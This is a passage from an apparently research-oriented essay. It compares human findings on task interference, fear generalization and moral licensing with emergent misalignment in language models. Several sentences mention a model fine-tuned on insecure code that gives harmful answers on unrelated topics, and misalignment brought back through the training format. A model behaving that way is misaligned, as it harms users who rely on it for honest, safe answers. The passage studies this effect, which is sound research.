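Korte and colleagues attribute this to the dimensionality of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions the hidden activity uses. They counted the directions needed to account for 99% of the variation and found that this number fell steeply with smaller starting weights. Two tasks rarely need the same directions when there are many, so separate modules add little, but when there are few, the tasks overlap and separate modules prevent one from overwriting the other. However, the size of the starting weights also affects how training proceeds, so dimensionality may not be the only cause.

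With the smallest starting weights, Korte and colleagues' single network lost the most accuracy on task A in the far condition, where Holton and colleagues' networks had no interference. Korte and colleagues used recurrent units and shrank all the weights, including those to the output, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. The finding that very different tasks don't interfere may therefore depend on the kind of network.

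### People gain from practising one task at a time

The plant tasks used different plants, so no plant needed two conflicting answers. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) set a harder problem in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, where the same trees needed different answers in different places. People decided whether to plant each tree in one of two gardens. Success depended on how leafy the tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Nobody told people these rules, but they saw a picture of the garden before each tree.

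About 200 people had 200 training trials for each garden. Some finished training on one garden before starting the other (blocked training), while others trained on both in random order (interleaved training). One group switched gardens every 20 trials, and another switched every 2. The test mixed both gardens, used new trees and gave no feedback.

The fully blocked group did better than the interleaved group by about half a standard deviation. It did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although its members had experienced only one change during training. The interleaved group more often used a single compromise rule for both gardens, judging leaves and branches together.

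An image-recognition network trained by backpropagation did the opposite. It reached almost perfect accuracy with interleaved training, but with blocked training its accuracy on the previous garden fell to chance after each switch.

*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* helps explain why this task was much harder for networks than the far condition of the plant task. In its mathematical model, forgetting is catastrophic when two tasks have similar inputs but need different outputs, and fairly harmless when they have different inputs but need similar outputs. The gardens used the same trees with different rules, whereas the far condition changed both the rule and the plants.

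Blocked practice isn't always better for people. When Flesch and colleagues rotated the two rules so that each depended on a mixture of leaves and branches, the blocked and mixed training groups scored about the same. The blocked group still had more accurate rules but made more random errors. Other studies have found advantages for mixed practice in sports and mathematics. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) found that mixing two tasks hurt people's performance more when the tasks had similar structures.

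Participants' prior knowledge of the trees also affected their learning. Before training, some participants arranged pictures of the trees by similarity, and those who laid them out along separate axes for leaves and branches gained more from blocked training. Flesch and colleagues gave a network comparable knowledge by first training it to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees, without any gardens. This pretraining reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. The networks with and without pretraining both used backpropagation in the main training, so the difference came from their representations.

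### Task representations at right angles

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of about 30 people doing a similar task after training had raised their accuracy from 64% to 88%. The researchers compared the patterns of activity for every pair of trees and gardens and tested which geometric arrangement best matched the similarities.

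In parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, the best-matching pattern was one in which activity varied along one direction with leaves in one garden and along a perpendicular direction with branches in the other. The irrelevant feature in each garden had much less effect. In the early visual cortex, however, activity mostly followed the number of branches in both gardens.

Representing two tasks at right angles can prevent interference, but it is not evidence of a special learning rule, because a network with small starting weights developed the same arrangement under ordinary gradient descent when the two tasks were mixed. Rich learning therefore does not always carry what is learned on one task over to another. It produced a shared representation when one rule nearly worked for both sets of plants, and separate representations when the context determined which feature mattered.

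The scans also can't show how the arrangement formed, because they took place after training. Recordings from two monkeys on a related task gave strong support for right angles in only one of them.

### A gate that the network learns

Ordinary networks develop separate representations from mixed practice, but people can develop them from blocked practice. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change to a network that would reproduce the human results.

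They first set the gate by hand. Each hidden unit received a positive signal in one task and a negative signal in the other, so about half the units were available for each task. The rest of the network learned by ordinary gradient descent. With blocked training, the network no longer forgot the first task. A unit that is silent during the second task has zero responsiveness (the factor f′ in the gradient update), so training on that task cannot change the unit's incoming weights.

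They then let the network learn the gate, in three steps on each trial:

1. The network receives a picture and a signal for the current task.
2. Backpropagation updates the weights to reduce the error.
3. Oja's rule, the self-limiting form of Hebbian learning described earlier, updates the weights into the hidden layer.

Oja's rule finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. In this set-up, that was the difference between the two task signals. Hidden units therefore came to receive a positive signal from one task and a negative signal from the other, as in the version with the gate set by hand.

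This accounts for learning one task after another, but not for people's difficulty with mixed practice. For that, Flesch and colleagues made the task signal "sluggish", so that some of it carried over from earlier trials:

signal now = (1 − α) × current task + α × previous signal

If the tasks alternate and α is 0.5, the signal settles at 67% for the correct task and 33% for the other. In a long block, the signal for the correct task approaches 100%. Mixed practice therefore blurs the signal that the network needs to separate the tasks, which pushed the network towards the same compromise rule that people used.

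With both additions and the same 200 trials per task that people had, the network did better after blocked than after interleaved training, and it reproduced the main kinds of error that people made. But the Hebbian step needed careful tuning, and the network forgot more as the blocks grew longer. In a larger network that took the actual tree pictures as input, the task signal was no longer the main source of variation, and Flesch and colleagues had to restrict the Hebbian step to the weights from the task signal.

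### How well gates work with many tasks

Two tasks are easy to separate by splitting a network in half. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, tested a gate on long sequences. For each task, a fixed signal switches some hidden units off and leaves the others on. In one test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits 100 times over, with the pixels shuffled in a new way for each task. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* gives the average accuracies after all 100 tasks:

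| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gating alone | about 61% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | about 70% |
| Synaptic intelligence | about 82% |
| Gating with synaptic intelligence | above 90% |

Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence both make a weight harder to change if it mattered for earlier tasks. A gate needs such help because tasks still share connections. If each task leaves a random 20% of the units on, a connection between two hidden units is in use for 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of tasks. In a sequence of 100 tasks, about four share each connection, and the later ones can overwrite what was learned in the earlier ones. Combining a gate with this protection also worked with reinforcement learning. The Polsky Center's *Human Brain-Inspired Algorithm for Neural Network “Memory”* reports an average of 96.4% there, on a different set of tasks.

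These gates depend on knowing which task is current. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls this a common assumption and says that inferring the context has proved difficult. Some designs put the gate in model dendrites. *Avoiding Catastrophe* gives every hidden neuron one dendritic segment for each task, so that each segment can learn to recognise its task's context signal. Dendritic gated networks combine such a gate with a local learning rule. This makes them closer to the brain but less useful for separating the two explanations, because either the gate or the rule could be responsible if such a network forgets little.

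### Learning rule, gate or order of practice

Flesch and colleagues changed the order of practice while keeping the tasks the same, and found that order affects people. The same change had opposite effects on people and ordinary networks, so order alone can't explain the difference between them. Adding a gate to the models removed the forgetting, even when they learned only by backpropagation, and better representations also helped. None of these comparisons replaced backpropagation with a local rule while keeping the gate and the representations the same, so none shows that the learning rule makes people different from networks.

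Local plasticity could still matter indirectly by building the gate, as Oja's rule did in the network. Everyday surroundings may provide the signals it needs. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* gives the example of an adult who works in an office and drinks in a bar, and whose surroundings indicate which behaviour is appropriate. A programmer's bad habit could stay at the office for the same reason. The near condition suggests that the habit would be more likely to spread to similar work. If the programmer also keeps a local club's accounts, on the same computer and in much the same way, they may stop checking those figures too.

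## When brains spread a lesson widely: fear and trauma

In the plant and garden tasks, people who applied a lesson too widely lost only some accuracy. Lessons about danger have higher stakes and can spread widely. Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) give the example of someone who has a panic attack in one shopping mall and comes to fear all shopping malls.

Fear conditioning is learning to fear a harmless stimulus because something unpleasant follows it. In mammals, signals about the stimulus and the unpleasant event meet in the amygdala, and the synapses that carry the stimulus signal grow stronger. Lissek (2012) notes that species from snails to primates learn fear by conditioning. Snails have no cortex, so this kind of learning can't depend on the tailored error signals that the cortex may send to distant neurons. Fear is therefore a good test of whether local plasticity keeps a lesson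 narrow.

### Measuring how far fear spreads

The experiment by Lissek and colleagues, which became a common design, uses ten rings of increasing size:

1. The participant sees only the largest and the smallest ring. One of them, the danger ring, usually ends with a mild electric shock to the wrist. The other, the safety ring, never does.
2. The participant then sees all ten rings in a mixed order. Some shocks continue after the danger ring so that the fear doesn't fade.
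3. On half the trials, a burst of noise makes the participant blink, and a sensor under the eye measures how strongly. Fear makes the blink stronger. On the other trials, the participant rates the risk of a shock.

Plotting the responses against ring size gives a generalization gradient, a curve that shows how the learned fear weakens as the rings grow less like the danger ring. (The name has nothing to do with gradient updates.)

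An invented example shows how the curve relates to spread. Two people rate from 0 to 100 how much they expect a shock. Before training, both give every ring a 10. After training, both give the danger ring a 90, a change of 80.

| Steps from the danger ring | Steep gradient: rating | Spread | Flat gradient: rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 82 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.2 | 66 | 0.7 |
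| 3 | 14 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 34 | 0.3 |

The average spread is 0.19 for the first person and 0.6 for the second, although both learned the same amount about the danger ring. The starting rating matters too. Someone who rated every ring 40 before training might still rate distant rings 40 afterwards, which would look like broad fear but involve no spread.

A local rule can produce such a curve. Rings of similar size activate many of the same neurons, so strengthening the synapses from those neurons also raises the response to rings that were never paired with a shock. The overlap formula for one layer of weights applies here too.

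### Panic, generalized anxiety and post-traumatic stress

Lissek and colleagues tested 19 people with panic disorder and 19 healthy people. The table shows how much stronger the blink was for each group of rings than for the safety ring, in standard deviations. Dividing each figure by the danger ring's figure gives only a rough estimate of spread, because the standard deviations may differ between rings.

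| Rings | Healthy: effect | Spread | Panic disorder: effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ring | 1.27 | | 1.14 | |
| Closest in size | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second closest | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Third closest | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Furthest | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The average is 0.29 for the healthy group and 0.52 for the patients. By the blink measure, the two groups had learned about equally well before the in-between rings appeared, so this compares them at close to equal performance on the trained stimuli. The risk ratings are harder to interpret because the patients already rated the safety ring as more dangerous, and the danger ring as less dangerous, than the healthy group did.

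Lissek, Kaczkurkin and colleagues, in *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Is Associated With Overgeneralization of Classically Conditioned Fear*, gave the same test to 22 people with generalized anxiety disorder, who worry excessively about many things, and 26 healthy people. The patients blinked about as strongly at the rings closest to the danger ring as at the danger ring itself, a spread of about 1 over that first step, while the healthy group blinked less strongly at those closest rings. When the researchers left out ten patients who also had social anxiety disorder, the difference between the groups' response gradients was no longer statistically significant, though the remaining patients' gradient had the same shape. An earlier experiment by other researchers found no sign that fear spreads more widely in people with generalized anxiety.

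The ring test has also shown flatter gradients in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *Fear learning circuitry is biased toward generalization of fear associations*, Morey, Dunsmoor and colleagues (2015) showed faces with different intensities of fear to 67 military veterans, 32 of whom had PTSD. Several brain areas responded more strongly to the graded faces in the veterans with PTSD than in those who had been through trauma without developing the disorder.

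These are small experiments, and larger collections of data show a weaker effect. *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper, van Dis and colleagues, 2022) combined 16 studies, with 439 patients and 428 comparison participants in total. Fear spread significantly further in the patients. No feature of the patients or the methods significantly changed this result, though 16 studies are too few to rule out such differences. *Are Fear Learning Processes Altered in Obsessive‐Compulsive Disorder* (Sobania, Härpfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as small and warns of possible publication bias. Psychologists usually call an effect small if it is between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. At that size, 58% to 69% of patients would generalize more than the average comparison participant, compared with 50% if there were no difference. *Fear one,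 fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022) reports a second meta-analysis. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, a plan for a long-term study, describes the increase in generalization across the two meta-analyses as modest but consistent.

Sobania and colleagues' own experiment tested 156 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, social anxiety disorder, a specific phobia or none of these. Fear spread to the shape most like the danger cue to the same extent in every group, whether measured by blinks, brain waves or expectations of shock. But participants with more bodily symptoms of anxiety expected a shock more strongly after that shape, whatever their diagnosis.

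*Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* found no relation between the usual measures of generalization and anxious traits in samples of 1,175 and 256 healthy people. It also reports that the measures are unreliable, especially those based on sweating, and unreliable measures can hide real correlations. But that probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a true correlation of 0.3 would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,175 even if noise cut it to 0.18.

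Patients may differ from other people less in how far their fear spreads than in how slowly they learn that something is safe. *Fear and Safety Learning in Anxiety- and Stress-Related Disorders*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, found that patients responded more strongly to safety cues, but found no difference in how well they separated danger from safety. It did not cover generalization gradients. Sobania (2026) says in *Fear and Safety Learning in Anxiety-Related Psychopathology* that high heterogeneity among the 77 studies limits what they show together. *Computational modeling of threat learning reveals links with anxiety and neuroanatomy* fitted separate rates for safety learning and threat generalization, and linked more severe anxiety to slower safety learning but not to wider generalization.

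The healthy groups matter more than the patients for the case against backpropagation, because healthy people respond to rings that never came with a shock, whether or not patients respond differently.

### Fear that follows meaning

Rings that differ by a few tenths of an inch are much more alike than insecure code and marriage advice. Fear that spreads by meaning is a better comparison. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* gives the example of a person trapped in an elevator who later fears airplanes and crowds, which look nothing like an elevator.

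Experimenters can create such links from nothing. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, used abstract figures that belonged together only because the experimenters had decided so:

1. Participants saw one figure and chose a partner for it from a set. Feedback on their choices taught them two categories of four figures each.
2. One figure from the first category then came with an electric shock, and one from the second came without it.
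3. The researchers measured sweating and expectations of shock for the other figures.

Fear spread to the other members of the first category. Feedback in the first step had given the figures a shared role, and the fear spread according to that role, much as a shared target linked unrelated inputs in Bordelon and Pehlevan's network.

Fear can also spread within natural categories. *Words putting pain in motion* describes an experiment in which several kinds of tool were paired with a painful stimulus, and people then showed more fear of other tools. Morey and colleagues later used a version of this design, with animals or tools, in people with PTSD. According to Levine (2020), in *A comment on Morey et al. (2020)*, the brain response to the category paired with shocks, relative to the neutral category, was larger in patients than in veterans without PTSD, but the results only partly matched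 the researchers' expectations. Levine also cites evidence from healthy people that unpleasant learning changes how the brain represents concepts.

So a few shocks can change the response to things related to the trained example only in meaning, but the categories in these experiments are narrow. A person who learns to fear hammers and then fears saws does not fear everything, whereas a model trained on insecure code may give harmful answers about work, money and relationships.

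### What could make fear spread

The simplest explanation is that people can't tell the stimuli apart. In the generalized anxiety experiment, healthy people took longer to rate the rings closest in size to the danger ring than the danger ring itself, which suggests they were unsure. Patients showed no significant slowing. They might have failed to see the difference, or seen it and thought it unimportant. Training studies suggest that discrimination does matter. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* found that people who practised telling stimuli apart avoided harmless ones less, and Herzog, Andreatta and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Generalization of Conditioned Fear*, found that such training worked better with feedback and with stimuli relevant to the fear. But failure to tell stimuli apart can't explain fear that spreads through a category,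 because the figures in a category look quite different.

Fear learning may also make stimuli harder to distinguish. In animals, sensory neurons can retune after conditioning so that they respond more alike to the danger cue and similar stimuli. This retuning resembles feature learning in an artificial neural network.

Another proposal is that fear spreads further when the hippocampus is poor at pattern separation, the process that normally gives similar events distinct patterns of activity. In an invented example, two rings each activate 50 sensory neurons and share 40 of them. A delta rule using that code would have a spread of 0.8. If the hippocampus recodes the rings so that they share only 10 of 50 neurons, the same rule has a spread of 0.2. Weak pattern separation would therefore flatten the generalization gradient without any change in how synapses learn.

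Researchers have tested this in rodents by damaging the hippocampus, or the areas of cortex that send it input, which makes fear spread more from a danger cue to a similar safe one. The human evidence is correlational. During a version of the ring test, brain scans of people who had been through trauma without developing PTSD showed the lower front part of the hippocampus becoming more active once a stimulus was one step away from the danger cue. In people with PTSD, the stimulus had to be three steps away. But in the same scans, the PTSD group also showed stronger coupling between the hippocampus and an area that dampens fear, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

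An animal experiment with D-cycloserine, a drug that acts on the NMDA receptors involved in Hebbian strengthening, gives more direct evidence about plasticity. Animals given the drug before training became better at telling the danger cue from similar safe cues. In this case, helping a local learning mechanism work made its effects narrower. Local plasticity can produce broad or narrow fear, depending on how well it captures the difference between two situations.

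A third possibility is that the engrams of two experiences, the groups of cells that store them, share neurons, so recalling one may partly activate the other. In *Dentate gyrus ensembles gate context-dependent neural states and memory retrieval*, researchers tagged such cells in the dentate gyrus, an input region of the hippocampus, while animals were in one place, and later used a drug to reactivate them in other places. Activity patterns from the tagged place then reappeared more often in CA1, both in a new place and in a familiar one. A small group of cells can therefore bring an old context into a new situation, although in this experiment the researchers had to activate them.

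The overlap can form after the lesson. In *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days*, Zaki, Pennington and colleagues (2024) let mice explore a harmless box and gave them a strong shock in a different box two days later. While the mice rested afterwards, neurons from the two memories became active together, and the mice later froze in the harmless box too. The fear did not spread in the same way to a box that the mice explored after the shock.

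In the earlier calculation, replay strengthened a lesson but didn't change how far it spread. Replaying two memories together can make a lesson spread further by linking their representations. The link depends on when the two events happened rather than what they have in common, so a lesson could reach an unrelated subject.

Stress hormones could plausibly widen fear because they reach many brain regions at once, but the evidence in humans is limited. *Pre-Learning Stress That Is Temporally Removed from Acquisition Impairs Fear Learning* stressed people some time before fear conditioning and tested them the next day. Their blinks followed an ordinary generalization gradient, and stress did not significantly change it. Stress during or just after conditioning might act differently, and a laboratory stressor is a poor substitute for trauma.

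### How tightly fear can be confined

Fear can also stay tied to the place where it was learned. An animal shocked in one box often freezes there but behaves normally in a box that looks and smells different. Over time, the fear can spread to other places, and *Sex Differences in Remote Contextual Fear Generalization in Mice* studies this spread long after training.

Extinction, in which the danger cue appears repeatedly without the shock, is confined to its context even more reliably. If a rat learns to fear a tone in one box and the experimenter extinguishes the fear in a second box, the fear often returns when the rat hears the tone in the first box again. Psychologists call this renewal and take it to mean that extinction adds a new lesson tied to its context without erasing the old one. Renewal resembles the way Dubiński and colleagues brought misalignment back by using the training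 format.

Vervoort and colleagues found a related asymmetry. Extinguishing fear of the figure that had been paired with a shock also reduced fear of the other members of its category, but extinguishing fear of another member did not reduce fear of the original figure. Whether a lesson spreads from one stimulus to another can therefore depend on which of the two it concerns.

The same nervous system therefore confines some lessons and spreads others, and brains may have evolved to spread lessons about danger. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) sum up the reasoning as "better safe than sorry". If missing a real threat does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, an animal should react whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Generalizing fear widely is then a sensible response to uncertainty. Few other lessons involve such unequal harms. For example, a programmer who learns to skip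 a check at work gains nothing from treating every other task the same way.

Fear's dedicated circuits are another reason for caution. The amygdala can trigger freezing, a racing heart and a stronger startle together, so a small change in its inputs can alter many responses. Nobody has shown that honesty or concern for others has a comparable mechanism. However, generalization gradients are not unique to fear. *The impact of emotional valence on generalization gradients* notes that people and other animals show them for colours, sounds and line angles.

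Even severe experiences usually don't lead to PTSD, the outcome in which fear spreads most widely. About three quarters of adults go through a traumatic event at some point, but no more than about 8% of people exposed to trauma develop PTSD. Many of the others may still be warier than before, so this figure doesn't measure how far fear spreads. It is also unclear whether fear generalizes widely before the illness begins. Sobania tested people with a genetic or environmental risk of anxiety disorders and found no evidence that altered fear learning makes people vulnerable to them.

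Fear learning refutes the claim that local plasticity always keeps a lesson narrow, because one painful event can change responses to stimuli that came with no pain, including some that resemble the original only in meaning. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary human lessons spread as far as narrow fine-tuning does. The healthy group's average spread of 0.29 across the rings is close to the estimate of 0.25 for GPT-4o trained on insecure code, but the people were reacting to slightly smaller or larger circles, while the model was answering questions unrelated to code.

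## What one moral act does to the next

Fear conditioning changes what people expect to happen to them. Emergent misalignment changes how a model treats others, so a closer human comparison is whether doing one thing wrong makes a person behave worse in other ways. The case against backpropagation assumes that it doesn't, and that a programmer who skips a security check, for example, stays just as honest with friends and about money.

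Psychologists usually test this in a single session. Some participants do, recall or imagine something good or bad, while a control group does something neutral. Everyone then gets a chance to donate, cheat, help or choose between job candidates. Psychologists call the result consistency if the second act resembles the first, licensing if a good act leads to a worse one, and compensation if a bad act leads to a better one. The first act may also make no difference.

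### Why one act might change another

Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem set out in 1972, explains consistency by proposing that people work out what they are like partly from what they have done. Someone who gives to charity concludes that they are generous, and gives again. An act that requires more sacrifice should have a larger effect because it is better evidence of character.

Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, can also lead people to act consistently. People who think of themselves as honest can ease the discomfort of a lie by finding an excuse for it. How far the effect spreads could then depend on the excuse. An excuse like "everyone pads their expenses" makes it easier only to pad the next expenses claim, while "rules are for fools" would justify almost anything.

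Two other theories explain licensing. In the moral credits account, good deeds earn credit that a person can spend on bad ones. In the moral credentials account, a good deed changes how the next act looks. A manager who has just hired a woman can prefer a man for the next job without seeming sexist, even to themselves.

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that the theories disagree about whether an effect should carry over from one domain to another.

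| Theory | After a good act | Where the effect should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | More good acts | The same domain |
| Moral credits | Worse acts | Any domain, unless the second act would look hypocritical |
| Moral credentials | Worse acts | The same domain, if the second act is open to interpretation |

### From small requests to larger ones

The best-known evidence for consistency comes from the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request is meant to make people more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders for a small favour, such as displaying a little sign about safe driving or signing a petition to keep the state beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive carefully" in their front garden.

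Only 17% of householders who had not received the first request agreed to the large sign, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the small driving sign and 47% of those first asked to sign the petition. The petition differed from the large sign in both subject and task. It raised agreement by 30 percentage points and the small sign raised it by 59, which gives a spread of 30/59, or about 0.5. This is a rough estimate because each group had about 20 to 25 households, but it suggests that a good deed can affect a later one on another subject.

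Ferguson and colleagues combined 37 results from foot-in-the-door studies that used requests for help, donations or other good deeds. People who first received a small request were more willing to agree to a larger one, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. At that size, about 67% of them would be more willing than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the first request had no effect. The result held up after a correction for missing studies, but the typical study had only about 74 participants, and Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication.

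These studies test a narrow form of spread. The second request may be for a different cause, but both acts help someone who asks, so agreeing to both doesn't show that a person has become more honest or less prejudiced.

### The trouble with licensing

Research on licensing grew rapidly after *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In one experiment, participants who had been able to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another, choosing a woman or an African American for one job made participants more likely to reject a member of the same group for a second job. But the scenarios made the second workplace seem hostile to women or Black people, so some participants may have rejected the candidate to protect them.

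Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues that combined 91 results and found an average licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. It included only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing, so it left out most of the evidence for consistency. Published studies also tend to find larger effects than unpublished ones. When Kuper and Bott reanalysed the earlier data with two corrections for publication bias, one reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, slightly in the direction of consistency.

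Large replications have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments at many sites, tested one of Monin and Miller's designs on 3,286 people. The effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original. The original experiment had also found an unexpected difference between men and women, and that difference did not replicate. The original researchers pointed out in *Be careful what you wish for* (2016) that their theory had predicted only the overall effect.

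A later online replication, *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), also tested whether credentials carry over from sex to race. The entry in FORRT's replication atlas, *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, lists it as a failed replication and quotes its conclusion of "no support for a consistent moral credential effect". The test across domains may have had too little statistical power to settle whether credentials carry over. In the peer reviews published with Chambers's *Revisiting moral licensing* (2023), one reviewer asked the researchers to make clear that they had not designed their additional tests to have high power.

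Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, tried to check the whole field by repeating randomly chosen published experiments. They ran 22 online, with about two and a half times the original number of participants, and counted 25 separate findings after excluding one study.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
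| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of them only marginally significant. Five findings showed consistency, all in charitable giving or environmental behaviour. With 25 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce fewer than one significant result in each direction, so some of the consistency is probably real. But most single good deeds had no detectable effect on the next act.

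### When the first act is bad

Emergent misalignment starts with bad behaviour, so the most relevant experiments are the ones where people first do something wrong. Ferguson and colleagues analysed 132 results from such experiments and 217 from experiments that began with a good act. The table gives each average effect in standard deviations.

| First act | What researchers measured next | Results | Average effect | After correction for missing studies |
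|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small request for help | Agreeing to a larger request | 37 | 0.44, consistency | 0.47 |
| Other good acts | Good acts | 109 | 0.03, no clear effect | not calculated |
| Good acts | Bad acts | 67 | 0.25, licensing | 0.00 |
| Bad acts | Good acts | 113 | 0.27, compensation | 0.12 |
| Bad acts | Bad acts | 18 | 0.02, no clear effect | not calculated |

Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating the corrected figures as true effects because the corrections can overshoot when studies are small and varied. But they suggest that the licensing and compensation effects are smaller than they first appear.

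The last row is the closest to the programmer's case and shows no sign that one wrong leads to another, but it also has the least evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from an increase in bad behaviour of 0.28 standard deviations to a decrease of 0.24, so a modest tendency for wrongdoing to spread could easily have gone undetected. Some of the "bad acts" in these experiments were very mild, such as refusing a large request for help.

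When a bad act did have an effect, people tended to make up for it, sometimes in an unrelated way. In a 1969 experiment by Carlsmith and Gross, people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign. This effect crossed domains, but in the opposite direction to emergent misalignment, where a model trained on insecure code also behaves badly in unrelated domains.

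In a well-known 2010 paper, Francesca Gino, Michael Norton and Dan Ariely reported that people who wore sunglasses they believed to be counterfeit cheated more on unrelated tasks. This would be close to a human version of emergent misalignment, but it is weak evidence until it is independently replicated. Gino and Ariely also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted in 2021 because of fabricated data, and journals later retracted three more of Gino's papers over concerns about their data. Both have denied fabricating data, and the sunglasses paper is not among the four retracted papers.

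### Small lies that grow

Repeated wrongdoing may have effects that a single act does not. Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot tested this in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016). Participants saw a clear picture of a jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse view, on how much money it held. In rounds where participants could earn more by exaggerating at the partner's expense, their exaggerations grew over time. When lying helped only the partner, participants still lied, but the lies did not grow.

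The researchers scanned some participants' brains during the task. The amygdala, which also takes part in fear learning, responded less to self-serving lies as the rounds went on. A larger drop in its response from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the following round. Garrett and colleagues interpret this as emotional adaptation, in which lying feels less unpleasant with repetition, so discomfort does less to restrain it.

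The timing fits that interpretation, but a correlation can't establish that the fading response caused the lies to grow. Participants might also have learned that nobody would challenge them. The retractions above don't involve this experiment, although Ariely was one of its four authors.

The experiment tested one kind of lie, so it shows escalation only within that domain. If the amygdala's response restrains wrongdoing in general, weakening it through lies about pennies should make other offences easier too. If the response adapts only to that situation, participants should be as honest as before once they leave the laboratory. Giving them an unrelated chance to steal or break a promise afterwards could have distinguished these possibilities.

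### How well do effects cross domains?

The clearest claims about spread between different domains come from research on environmental behaviour, where psychologists call it spillover. Truelove and colleagues found in 2016 that inducing people to recycle made them more supportive of a campus fund for green projects, a different act but still an environmental one. Mazar and Zhong reported an effect on much less related behaviour in 2010, when people who had bought environmentally friendly products went on to cheat and steal more in a laboratory task. Urban and colleagues failed to replicate that result in 2019.

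The meta-analyses provide a broader comparison, though the studies in each group differ in more than their domains.

| Effect | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, Rotella and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Compensation, Ferguson and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The licensing figures come from Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments. Neither difference between domains was statistically significant. At face value, both ratios give a spread of about 1.4, which would mean that an act affects unrelated behaviour at least as much as similar behaviour. But these averages do not account for missing studies, and dividing one doubtful effect by another gives a very unreliable ratio.

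The experiments suggest that most single acts have little or no effect on the next one, and that the subject of the second act doesn't reliably make a difference. They offer little support for the idea that an act has a strong effect inside its domain and none outside it. The programmer may stay honest with friends after skipping one check simply because one skipped check changes very little.

The evidence also covers a very short time. Ferguson and colleagues excluded any study that measured the second act in a later session, because other events could have affected it, so their results describe effects over minutes or perhaps an hour. Freedman and Fraser's two-week delay is unusually long, and none of these experiments followed people for years, as long as a bad habit at work might last.

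### What decides the direction

One proposal is that people repeat an act when they see it as an expression of who they are. According to the 2016 review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, consistency is more likely when people think abstractly about how an act connects to their values, and licensing is more likely when they think concretely about what they did. In a 2013 experiment, Cornelissen and colleagues found a similar pattern for bad acts. People who recalled something unethical and thought about it in terms of moral values then shared less money and cheated more, while those who thought about its immediate consequences shared more and cheated less.

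The pattern is much less clear across the whole literature. Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments that drew attention to a person's identity with those that drew attention to the act, and found no significant difference between them, whether the initial deed was good or bad. The same exercise can also have different results. Writing about their own moral traits made people less generous in a 2009 experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues, made them more helpful in one by Aquino and colleagues the same year, and had no effect when Blanken and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014.

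The cost of the first act may also matter. Gneezy and colleagues reported in 2012 that costly good deeds led to more good deeds, while free ones led to licensing, as self-perception theory predicts. Ferguson and colleagues found weak evidence for this. Real good acts went with consistency (0.16 standard deviations) and imagined ones went with licensing (0.17). But the difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for overlaps between study features, such as foot-in-the-door studies always using real acts. Whether an act is real or imagined is also only a rough measure of its cost.

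There is stronger evidence that moral licensing depends on being watched. Rotella and colleagues sorted experiments by whether participants knew someone would see their choices.

| Were participants watched? | Results | Participants | Licensing effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Partly or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
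| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

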